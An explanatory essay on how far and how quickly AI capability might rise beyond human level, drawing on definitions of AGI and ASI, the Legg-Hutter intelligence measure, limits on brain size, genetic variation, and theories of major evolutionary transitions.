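# How far and how long AI capabilities could grow beyond human level

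## What it means to exceed human level

Most forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) concern when machines will match people. Some researchers ask how much more capable AI could become after that, and for how many years it could keep improving before progress levels off. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea of AI growing beyond human level to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, and who expected such a machine to design better ones. This was speculation for decades, but it has become a practical concern now that many of the largest AI organisations treat human-level AI as a target for the next ten years. Societies will have one large adjustment to make if capability stops rising soon after that level, and a series of them if it keeps rising.

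"How far" refers to the limit, or the level at which capability stops rising, and "how long" refers to the time until growth flattens. We could know one without knowing the other. Suppose the limit is a million times human level on some agreed scale. A human-level system that doubles its capability every year would reach it in about twenty years, while one that doubles every decade would take about two centuries. If the limit were low, very fast growth could reach it within months.

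A limit may also be temporary. Ord separates ceilings on intelligence itself from ceilings caused by scarce resources, silicon chips, neural networks or gaps in the training data. A system at the limit of what silicon allows will stay there only until somebody builds a better kind of computer. Growth can therefore flatten and later resume, and we can't tell from a plateau alone what caused it.

### AGI, ASI and universal AI

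*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, uses three terms to define human level and what lies beyond it. The first, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system roughly as intelligent as a single person, performing at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Current models already beat people at many things and mainly lack generality, so a system that reaches the median on its weak tasks will be far above the median on its strong ones.

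Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. This is a much higher bar than Good's, which compared a machine with individuals. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. Millions of copies of a system working in parallel can count as one ASI. A system that matches human experts in every domain but does not exceed them falls somewhere between AGI and ASI.

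Genewein and colleagues illustrate the bar for ASI with an imagined group of tens of thousands of experts who work together on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and accumulated culture (such as textbooks) of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts' work adds up to hundreds of thousands of years, about as much as an entire specialised research field or a large corporation does in a decade.

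The date matters because people's tools, knowledge and organisation keep improving, and these are part of capability, meaning what a person or system can get done. An engineer with simulation software can finish in an afternoon a calculation that would have needed a roomful of people with slide rules. Without a fixed set of tools, the comparison would eventually become meaningless, since people could "match" an ASI on any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology is too little for people to do this.

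Because the 2010 test fixes the tools people can use, a system could pass it and still add little to a later research group whose members already work with strong AI. Genewein and colleagues considered a definition that would avoid this problem, under which a system is an ASI if it performs as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They rejected it partly because it could be much harder to meet and because it suggests that people would become obsolete, when people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

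Nobody is going to run the 2010 test, so the nearest substitute is the record of what research fields of that size achieved between 2010 and 2020, with tools that improved along the way. That record is precise enough to reveal a very large lead but not a small one.

Universal AI, the last of the three terms, refers to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI is the theoretical endpoint because it has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real machines can only approximate it from below.

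### The Legg-Hutter score

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a single score for general intelligence. The score is a mathematical version of an informal definition, which says that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter reached this definition by surveying some 70 informal definitions and condensing them into one, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011).

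An environment here is anything that takes in an agent's actions and returns observations and a reward. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time. If they are heavily biased, the best guess may be zero or two, and a good player notices this and switches. Chess and writing a novel also fit the definition. The agent's performance is its expected total reward, which is capped at 1 in every environment.

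The "wide range" consists of every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Legg and Hutter wanted this breadth to separate general ability from narrow skill. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

The score is the agent's average performance over all these environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. An average over infinitely many environments cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, and each additional bit of length halves the weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a polynomial that also fits these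 numbers gives 58. Putting more weight on simple environments favours agents that expect the simple pattern.

This scale is defined so that no agent can score above 1, however much computation it has, because the weights add up to at most 1 and no environment gives a total reward above 1. It is still unknown how close to AIXI a machine that people can build could come.

The standard objection is that nobody can compute the score, because no general procedure finds the shortest program that describes an environment and nobody can test an agent in infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness concede that the measure cannot evaluate real agents directly. As a substitute, they generated random programs in a minimal programming language, used each one as an environment and averaged the rewards that an agent collected. This works for small learning algorithms, but the choice of language matters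 because a language suited to lists produces many environments about lists.

Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that an agent's score depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer used to measure program length. It concludes that Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Hutter helped define, is "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with programs of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments need longer programs. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and decision-making but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights the measure gives to environments.

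These objections rule out using the score as a measuring instrument. They matter less for the way Genewein and colleagues use it, as a loose guide to what happens when one judges systems on broader and broader sets of tasks. The choice of weights also doesn't matter when one agent does better than another in every environment, because that agent gets the higher score whichever reference machine one picks.

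### Is there a ladder of intelligence?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do. Calculators exceed people at arithmetic, but nobody calls them superhuman minds.

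Kelly's second argument is that every engineering design trades some qualities against others, so he expects a mind built to do everything to do each thing worse than a specialist would. After two centuries of industry, machines can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

The usual reply to the point that intelligence has many dimensions is that one party can lead on all of them. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which combines running, throwing, hitting and other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at the job than an amateur because he is better at each component. A reader objected in the comments that everyone knows the component skills of a centre fielder, while nobody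 has an agreed list for intelligence. That is fair, but superiority is possible even if the lack of a list makes it harder to verify.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell goes further in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), arguing that one party can gain power over another by leading on most of the dimensions that matter, even if it doesn't lead on all of them. Chimpanzees, for example, probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. On Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees' survival depends on human decisions.

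The trade-off argument may well hold for a single system of fixed size. It is much weaker against ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it, because their ASI may be a collective with as many specialists as it needs. Kelly grants that machines as a class surpass individual people at physical feats, and a collective of specialised AIs is more like a class of machines than a single machine.

Kelly is right, however, that different capabilities have no common unit. A system that beats expert groups at nearly everything is above them, but how far above is unclear because there is no agreed way to add a lead in mathematics to a lead in persuasion.

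### How the scale changes the answer

The size of a lead is ambiguous even on a single dimension. Chess shows this most clearly, because it has an established rating system, Elo, on which several hundred points now separate the best programs from the best people. If the stronger player leads by D points, the expected score (one for a win, half for a draw) is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

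The odds, meaning the stronger player's expected points divided by the weaker player's, are 10^(D/400), where D is the stronger player's rating lead. A lead of 700 rating points gives odds of 10^1.75, or about 56. The stronger player is therefore expected to take about 56 of every 57 points, an expected score of 0.98.

| Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
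| 350 | 7.5 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 700 | 56 to 1 | 0.98 |
| 1,050 | 422 to 1 | 0.998 |
| 1,400 | 3,162 to 1 | 0.9997 |

The same game results can look like linear growth, exponential growth or a plateau, depending on the measure. If a program gains 350 Elo points every five years against an opponent that never improves, its rating rises in a straight line. Its odds grow exponentially, by a factor of 7.5 every five years, while its expected score climbs steeply at first and then seems to stall just below 1.

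Ord uses chess to show that whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale. Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them, so steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in odds. Papers that contrast "linear" progress in chess with exponential progress elsewhere may only be comparing a logarithmic scale with an ordinary one. Kelly's claim that there is "zero evidence" of exponential growth in intelligence by any measure has the same problem. Neither scale is the true one, and the choice is even more open for general intelligence, because nobody agrees even on what to rate.

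Some statements remain true when the scale changes. If one system ranks above another in Elo, it also ranks above it in odds and in expected score. Ord points out that a quantity that grows without bound still does so when replaced with its logarithm. This is not true on a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers. As a system's errors become rarer, the average time between them can go to infinity while its accuracy rises only to 100%. Ord sees a similar pattern in the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but other systems could still solve much harder problems with much less computation.

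Calling an AI "a thousand times smarter than a person" means little without a stated unit. The 2010 test at least uses units that have meaning outside the test: a number of experts, a number of years and a date for the experts' tools.

### Effective compute

Many forecasters sidestep the problem by measuring what goes into AI. They usually measure effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, a company that adopts it triples its effective compute without buying more chips. Forecasters count this growth in orders of magnitude, each of which is a tenfold increase. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown by about one order of magnitude a year.

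Effective compute is easier to estimate than intelligence, but inferring capability from it requires an assumption about how the two are related. Each tenfold increase in effective compute might add the same amount of capability, in which case exponential growth in effective compute would produce only linear growth in capability. Capability might instead rise in proportion to effective compute, and so grow exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues leave open both possibilities and everything in between, and the answer depends partly on the scale used to measure capability.

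Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would produce a system that excels at everything. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a program can check. On problems without such a check, performance could level off while effective compute continues to grow.

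## Whether the human brain is near a limit

The human brain is the only known system that works at human level on nearly every cognitive task, so it is the obvious place to look for a limit near that level. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, *Science AMA series*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". In his view, humans filled that niche because they got there first, not because they were especially well adapted to it.

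### The minimum-ability argument

Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?*, a blog post, spells out the reasoning behind this view. In steps, it runs:

1. A species needs some minimum of intelligence to start a technological civilisation.
2. Evolution raises intelligence slowly, over millions of years.
3. A species that reaches the minimum starts a civilisation soon afterwards, by evolution's standards.
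4. Civilisation then develops too fast for evolution to add much more intelligence.
5. The first civilised species is therefore still near the minimum when it begins to wonder how intelligent it is.
6. The minimum is unlikely to coincide with the maximum, so there is probably room above.

The post estimates about 50 million years for the step from rat-like animals to chimpanzees, 5 million from chimpanzee to human brains, and 12,000 from the first farms to today. Fossil skulls support the slow rise, showing that the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in volume over about the last three million years.

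The claim that civilisation follows soon after the minimum is harder to defend. People with brains about as large as today's lived at least 200,000 years ago, yet farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Several long-separated populations then started farming within a few thousand years of one another. If a lack of intelligence had been what held them back, each would have had to cross the threshold separately at almost the same time. The end of the last ice age is a simpler explanation, and it implies that people had already been intelligent enough for a long time. But people didn't start farming during an earlier warm period, more than 115,000 years ago, so either intelligence rose in between or they still lacked something else, such as knowledge built up over generations. Even a delay of 200,000 years is only 4% of the time since our ancestors were chimpanzee-like, so "near the minimum"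 may still be roughly right.

The argument that humans are near the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation also assumes that intelligence was the last requirement to evolve. A dolphin species might be far above that minimum but never start a civilisation because it lacked hands or something like them. If its descendants evolved hands, they would start one with more intelligence than they needed. Human ancestors had capable hands and walked upright before most of the growth in their brains, which suggests that their intelligence did come late. But nobody knows when language arrived, so it could have come later still.

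Technically Exists asserts, without genetic evidence, that 12,000 years is too short for noticeable change. That is about 450 human generations, and breeders have transformed crops and livestock in fewer. The answer depends on how strongly selection favoured intelligence, which is disputed. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites research on the recent acceleration of adaptive selection in humans, but that research concerns genes in general. If selection kept raising intelligence, people today are somewhat above the minimum. That would weaken Bostrom's description of them, but it would also mean that the human brain still had room to improve.

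The last step of the argument infers that humans are below the maximum possible intelligence because they are near the minimum that a civilisation requires. That minimum has no known connection to the most intelligence that physics allows, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the two were equal. The argument removes one reason for thinking that people are near the limit, which is that no cleverer species exists, but it doesn't show whether the limit is slightly or enormously higher.

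### What follows from having evolved

Shulman and Bostrom point out a gap in the common argument that engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence because a blind evolutionary process did. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might take so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. Either way, every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution produced its ancestors, so it can't tell from its own existence which case it is in. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

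How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from everyone who exists. Your chance of being in those rooms was 100% if the coin landed heads and 1% if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you consider your room number, which cancels the evidence from the number and leaves the odds even.

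The Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution produces far more observers. Self-sampling alone does not, so anyone relying on it needs evidence that the selection effect cannot explain. Shulman and Bostrom find such evidence in animals outside the human line. Octopuses and people last shared an ancestor, a tiny worm-like creature, at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use independently. Crows and elephants also evolved similar abilities separately.

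The timing of evolution on Earth is also evidence against a long series of hard steps on the way to intelligence, where a hard step is one that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where every hard step succeeds, the steps tend to be about evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last one and the end of habitability. Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left, which is more than a long series would usually leave. In one model with seven hard steps, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. The same reasoning suggests at most one hard step in the six million years since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

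The selection effect concerns how hard it is to reach human intelligence, so it does not directly affect the argument that higher intelligence is possible. Even if human brains were a one-in-10^1000 accident, a larger or faster version might still work better. But the effect does weaken one inference that supports the argument. Technically Exists takes the quick transition from chimpanzee to human brains as a sign of gradual improvement that could have continued. Observers might see the same quick transition if it had included a single piece of extraordinary luck, and in that case further improvement might be less smooth.

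### A scaled-up primate brain

Herculano-Houzel (2009) argues in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that the human brain has no unique design. If it did, other species would reveal little about what a still larger brain could do. She and her colleagues developed a method of counting neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei, then staining the nuclei and counting them under a microscope. They found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, as many as expected in a primate brain of its size. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only 19% of its neurons, a share of neurons similar to that in other mammals.

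Primate brains pack their neurons unusually tightly. According to Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), having ten times as many neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times larger, but a primate brain only 10 or 11 times larger. This helps explain why capuchin monkeys, with 52-gram brains, behave more flexibly than capybaras, with 75-gram brains.

An elephant's brain is three times the size of a human's. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. Herculano-Houzel told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, that the elephant's cortex is twice the size of a person's but has a third as many neurons. She concludes that the number of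 neurons in the cortex limits cognitive ability, provided the cerebellum also has enough neurons.

On this account, people pulled ahead of other primates by having more of the same brain tissue, and the scaling rule sets no limit at 86 billion neurons. But the rule relates the number of neurons to brain mass, so it doesn't show how much ability each additional neuron adds. The comparison also can't be extended beyond people, because there is no species with more cortical neurons whose abilities are known.

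Some researchers also put more weight on organisation. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in people and 17% in chimpanzees. These proportions come from early anatomical work, but Herculano-Houzel says modern measurements have overturned the idea that the human prefrontal cortex is unusually enlarged. She accepts that regions can grow at different rates, which is compatible with each region following the primate rule.

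### Diminishing returns from size

A brain with more neurons uses more energy, so its owner needs more food. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* reports that the brain makes up 2% of human body mass and uses about 20% of the body's energy. A gorilla, with 30 billion neurons, already has to eat for about eight hours a day. Herculano-Houzel thinks that cooking let human ancestors escape this constraint by making more calories available from the same food. If energy use rises in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain with twice as many would weigh about 3 kilograms and use a third of the body's energy, the total of which would also be higher.

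Wiring also becomes harder as the cortex gains neurons. In primates, the number of cortical neurons with long-range connections grows as N^0.841, where N is the total number of neurons in the cortex, and the average length of those connections grows as N^0.242. A cortex with ten times the neurons has only seven times as many with long-range connections, and those connections are 1.7 times as long on average. If connectivity stayed constant, the volume of the cortex would grow as N^(4/3), or more than 21-fold for a tenfold increase in neurons. Larger primate brains save space by relying more on local connections. This need not make them much worse at thinking, since a few long links can be enough for fast communication across a network.

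The neuroscientist Michel Hofman argues in *Evolution of the human brain* that processing capacity would peak at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres and that larger brains would become less efficient. That is two to three times the present volume, so by his estimate the human brain is still some way below the limit.

Birth restricts brain size more tightly, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Human infants are born with less than a third of their adult brain volume. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the size of the human brain mainly to fast foetal growth continuing into infancy, which required changes in only a few genetic regulators. It also denies that other animals simply lacked the time to evolve more complex brains. If bigger brains take so little genetic change and are still rare, their disadvantages probably outweigh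 their benefits for most animals.

Evolution stops adding intelligence when more of it would leave animals with fewer offspring, even if a larger brain would think better. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligence can require more energy and a slower childhood, and that learning is less useful to animals that are likely to die young.

### Hsu's calculation from genetic variation

The physicist Stephen Hsu argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that existing human genes could produce people far more intelligent than anyone yet born. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence test scores, and everyone carries a mixture of versions that raise scores and versions that lower them. Hsu considers a person who has the score-raising version in every case.

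Suppose that variants matter at N places in the genome and that the worse version in each has a small frequency p. An average person then carries pN worse versions, and this number varies between people with a standard deviation of about √(pN). If all the variants have equal effects that simply add up, replacing every worse version raises ability by

pN / √(pN) = √(pN) standard deviations.

Hsu puts N at about 10,000. He leaves out p for simplicity and gets a gain of √10,000, or 100, standard deviations, which he translates into more than 1,000 IQ points in the magazine Nautilus. If p is included and set to 0.1, a value Hsu uses in an example of his own, an average person has 1,000 worse versions and the gain falls to about 32 standard deviations. Hsu guesses that the mathematician John von Neumann was about 6 standard deviations above average.

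The estimate of N is also uncertain. Hsu compared the genomes of several thousand people and found a difference of about 40 variants per standard deviation of ability, which is less than the statistical noise of 50 to 100 variants. He treats the result as a rough upper bound, arguing that a much larger N would have shown up clearly.

The absence from history of people 10 standard deviations above average in ability is weak evidence that they are impossible. If ability is normally distributed, such a person would appear about once in 10^23 births. Only about 100 billion people have ever lived, and the most able of them would be expected to be about 6.7 standard deviations above average. Selective breeding, however, has produced animals and plants that random mating never would. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day. After more than 100 generations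 of selection in maize, the strains bred for high and low oil content differ by about 32 of the original standard deviations, although this gap includes movement in both directions.

### Why the additive model may fail

Adding up the effects of genetic variants works well within a population. Hsu explains that this can hold even when genes interact strongly, because two rare variants seldom occur together. If each has frequency p, the pair has frequency p². But researchers measure each variant's effect in people who carry hundreds of other harmful variants. Nobody has a genome free of harmful variants, so nobody knows what removing the last few hundred would do.

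A slight bend in the relationship is enough to change the answer. Suppose that the true gain is x − x²/100, where x is the gain that the additive model predicts. This formula is only an illustration:

| Predicted gain (standard deviations) | Gain with a slight bend |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 10.6 |
| 32 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 0 |

Among ordinary people the two columns are almost the same. At 100 standard deviations the entire gain has disappeared.

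Physical limits can also stop a trait from increasing after it has responded to selection for generations. A hen takes roughly a day to form an egg, so breeding can't raise laying much beyond one egg a day, however many helpful genetic variants remain. A brain with every favourable variant could likewise run short of energy, or the variants could damage something else the person needs to survive.

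Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) ridicules the idea of turning every intelligence gene up to its maximum and objects that nobody knows what an IQ of 1,000 means. Hsu concedes that the meaning is unclear. IQ ranks people against a population, and at 100 standard deviations there is no population to rank them against. His more modest claim, that people could exceed von Neumann, is much safer because it extends the model only a little beyond what has been observed. In the table, even a predicted gain of 12 is mostly preserved.

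### The same constraints in machines

Many of the constraints on brains don't apply to machines. A resting person uses about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. One Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can draw 700 watts, and companies are investing in sites that use a gigawatt, the same power as 50 million brains.

| Constraint | Human brain | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | About 20 watts | Up to about a gigawatt at one site |
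| Size | About 1.5 kilograms, inside a skull | Whole buildings |
| Growth | Limited at birth, then slow | Engineers can add hardware later |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Switching rate | Up to a few hundred times a second | Billions of times a second |

Signal speed limits how large a system can become before delays between its parts slow it down. At 120 metres a second, a nerve signal takes 1.25 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels 250 kilometres. Moving data between chips still takes energy, and connections can become congested, but distance is a much smaller obstacle for machines than for brains.

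These ratios do not translate into ratios of intelligence. A processor does far less in one clock cycle than a brain does between two nerve impulses, because billions of neurons work at once. Genewein and colleagues also note that analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation. Even if a machine needed vastly more power than a brain to do the same work, it could still become more capable, because its owners can buy more power.

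Brains cannot be copied the way digital systems can. Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital system can duplicate its memories along with its program, and that identical copies can share what each has learned. A surgeon who trained for twenty years has to teach the next one slowly, through speech and practice. Such digital advantages grow with computing power, which is the main reason Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together.

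Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who sees a possible benefit in how little information people can take in and pass on. Because of this limit, people have to form deep models of the world and compress what they know into abstractions. A machine with much faster input and output might never need to do this. Training on human text seems to give AI systems some of these abstractions anyway, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that is enough.

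## Whether intelligence is evolution's last major step

Energy, wiring and birth limit how far evolution can enlarge a brain, but evolution has sometimes got round a limit by changing how it works. No single cell ever grew to the size of a whale, yet cells that stayed together after dividing eventually did. People who think that something will surpass human intelligence appeal to this longer history, and so do people who think that nothing will. Both often run together three claims:

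- Natural selection will produce something smarter than people.
- People can build something smarter than themselves.
- A new way of storing and passing on information will follow language, as language followed genes.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. Engineers might build a machine smarter than people even if natural selection never makes people smarter. A new kind of inheritance can also spread without making anything smarter. For example, the first cells with a nucleus organised their genes in a new way more than a billion years before any animal had a brain.

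### The eight major transitions

The best-known account of this history is *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith said that the transmission of information is what really matters in evolution, and that the way organisms store and transmit it has occasionally changed. The book lists eight such changes, and Szathmáry revised the list twenty years later.

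| Before | After | In the 2015 list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free replicating molecules | Molecules inside compartments | Kept |
| Separate genes | Chromosomes | Merged into the step above |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA and protein | Kept |
| Simple cells (prokaryotes) | Cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes) | Kept |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | Dropped as a separate step |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi | Kept |
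| Solitary animals | Colonies with non-breeding castes | Kept |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | Kept |

The revised list has seven entries, because Szathmáry added the origin of plastids, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight.

In a major transition, units that used to reproduce independently typically become able to reproduce only as part of a larger whole, they divide the work among themselves, and a new way of storing or transmitting information appears. The eukaryotic cell is a clear example. One microbe came to live inside another and lost most of its genes. It became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy, and neither partner can now reproduce alone.

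Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, notes that nobody claimed every transition has all the features. Language has one of them, a new way to transmit information. It lets people pass on what they have learned to anyone who understands them, relatives or not, and grammar lets them combine words into more messages than anyone could use. But people still have children as individuals, and human societies don't produce offspring societies as beehives do. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, therefore separates transitions in information from those that also create a new unit of natural selection, and finds it "challenging, but not impossible" to argue that humans came from the second kind. So language, the last step in the series, fits the criteria less well than most of the earlier steps.

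Other biologists have divided the same history differently. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists the eight transitions alongside Nick Lane's ten great inventions of evolution, which include sight and death, and Eugene Koonin's six transitions, which include viruses and end with the main groups of animals. *Evolution of information in major transitions* (Jablonka, 2005) counts the nervous system as a separate transition, because animals that can learn from one another have a second kind of heredity. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) identifies five transitions within the evolution of nervous systems alone, counting a change as a transition if it made it possible for new kinds of cognition to evolve later.

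The transitions on the list also don't form a single line of progress towards people, since insect colonies and plastids lie on other branches. Older forms of life survive after a transition, and bacteria still dominate the planet. Szathmáry points out that some increase in complexity would occur even if evolution had no direction. Life can't become simpler than some minimum, so lineages that change at random will spread towards greater complexity, and average complexity will rise. An increase of this kind gives no reason to expect natural selection to keep raising intelligence.

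### Machines as the next step

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler extended the series to machines. In a newspaper letter, "Darwin among the Machines", he traced machines from the lever to the steam engine as a naturalist would trace a family of animals, and concluded that people were creating their own successors. He expected humans to end up in the position of horses and dogs, well treated but no longer in charge. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler answered the objection that machines don't reproduce by pointing out that red clover can't reproduce without bees, yet nobody says it has no reproductive system.

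Butler had no example of a thinking machine. He argued from the fact that machines had improved much faster than animals, which is good evidence that they would keep improving but weak evidence that they would ever think. In his account, however, the claim about building does not depend on the claim about natural selection, because human effort improves machines, so they can overtake people even if people never change.

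Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, gave the series a different basis in blog posts from 2008. He described natural selection, brains and AI as optimising processes, meaning processes that find rare, useful arrangements among a vast number of useless ones. Natural selection does this without foresight and very slowly. A standard approximation for the time that a favourable gene takes to spread through a whole population is

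t ≈ 2 ln(N) / s generations,

where N is the size of the population and s is the gene's reproductive advantage. With N = 100,000 and an advantage of 3%, the gene needs about 770 generations, or some 20,000 years in humans. A brain can find a better way to catch fish in an afternoon. Culture then preserves the discovery, so that the next generation can start from it.

In Yudkowsky's account, brains and culture improve almost everything except the brain itself. A scientist can learn better methods but can't redesign her own neurons. An AI that could rewrite its own program would improve its ability to make further improvements, and Yudkowsky expected this to be as sharp a break as the arrival of brains. Robin Hanson, an economist who debated him at the time, thought improvements would come from many places and build up more gradually.

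Yudkowsky's argument is about what people can build, and it doesn't depend much on the earlier steps forming a pattern. Even if brains and culture had nothing important in common, an AI able to redesign itself would still have an ability that people lack. Whether such redesign would lead to large gains depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, and we can't learn that from the history of evolution.

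Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, uses Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's terms in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book on intelligence. He calls AI a major transition that joins people and machines in a new partnership. Earlier computers stored information and followed fixed programs, while human brains did nearly all complex modelling of the world. Artificial systems that can do such modelling will soon outnumber people. He also thinks that transitions are speeding up because better learners are better at learning how to learn, so each transition makes the next one easier.

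Agüera y Arcas also counts farming, cities and industry as transitions, placing them between language and AI. In support, he compares New Yorkers with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people who can walk into the jungle without tools and come out three days later with food. Few New Yorkers could do that, and he likens them to cells that can't survive outside a body. The comparison holds for survival but not for reproduction, because a New Yorker who moves to another country can have children there, while a liver cell can't start a new body. The same objection applies to counting AI as a transition, since people can still reproduce without it.

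AI fits the informational criterion much better. Language can already express an unlimited number of messages, so AI adds little to the range of what can be expressed, but it allows skills to be copied exactly, which brains can't do. This may be enough to count as a new kind of inheritance, but a copy is no more capable than the original. The claim that a new way of passing on information will follow language could therefore come true even if AI stayed at human level.

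### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

Some biologists ask whether people and AI could come to reproduce together, as the two microbes in the first eukaryotic cell did. Rainey argues that they could if some outside arrangement caused them to be passed on together, and his colleagues have tested the principle on bacteria. They grew mixtures of two strains, one glowing red and the other green, in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and started two new ones from each survivor. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both strains persisted. The researchers had made whole communities evolve as units, even though the strains had no tendency to cooperate.

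For people, the outside arrangement could be a law giving every child an AI device that contains what the parents' devices had learned. Some combinations of person and device would leave more descendants than others, and the descendants would inherit both parts. Rainey calls such a transition "imminently realizable". Such a law could plausibly come soon, but selection between the combinations would still depend on human births. At the 3% advantage used above, selection would take thousands of years to have much effect. Any faster change would have to come from the AI learning within a person's lifetime.

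In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey describes present AI as persisting and accumulating changes without offspring. He suggests that companies might be the first to have offspring. A firm could encode its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, copy the system to a new site and recruit people to work under it. Competition would then favour the firms whose copies did best. Rainey warns that the people in such a partnership could end up like mitochondria, which are essential to the cell but subordinate to its nucleus.

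The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, where Rainey works, describes the idea of a combined human and AI individual as still speculative. The idea also has little bearing on intelligence. The ancestor of mitochondria became simpler as it was absorbed. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) argues that even if people and AI became a single evolutionary individual, they would need further organisation to become a single mind.

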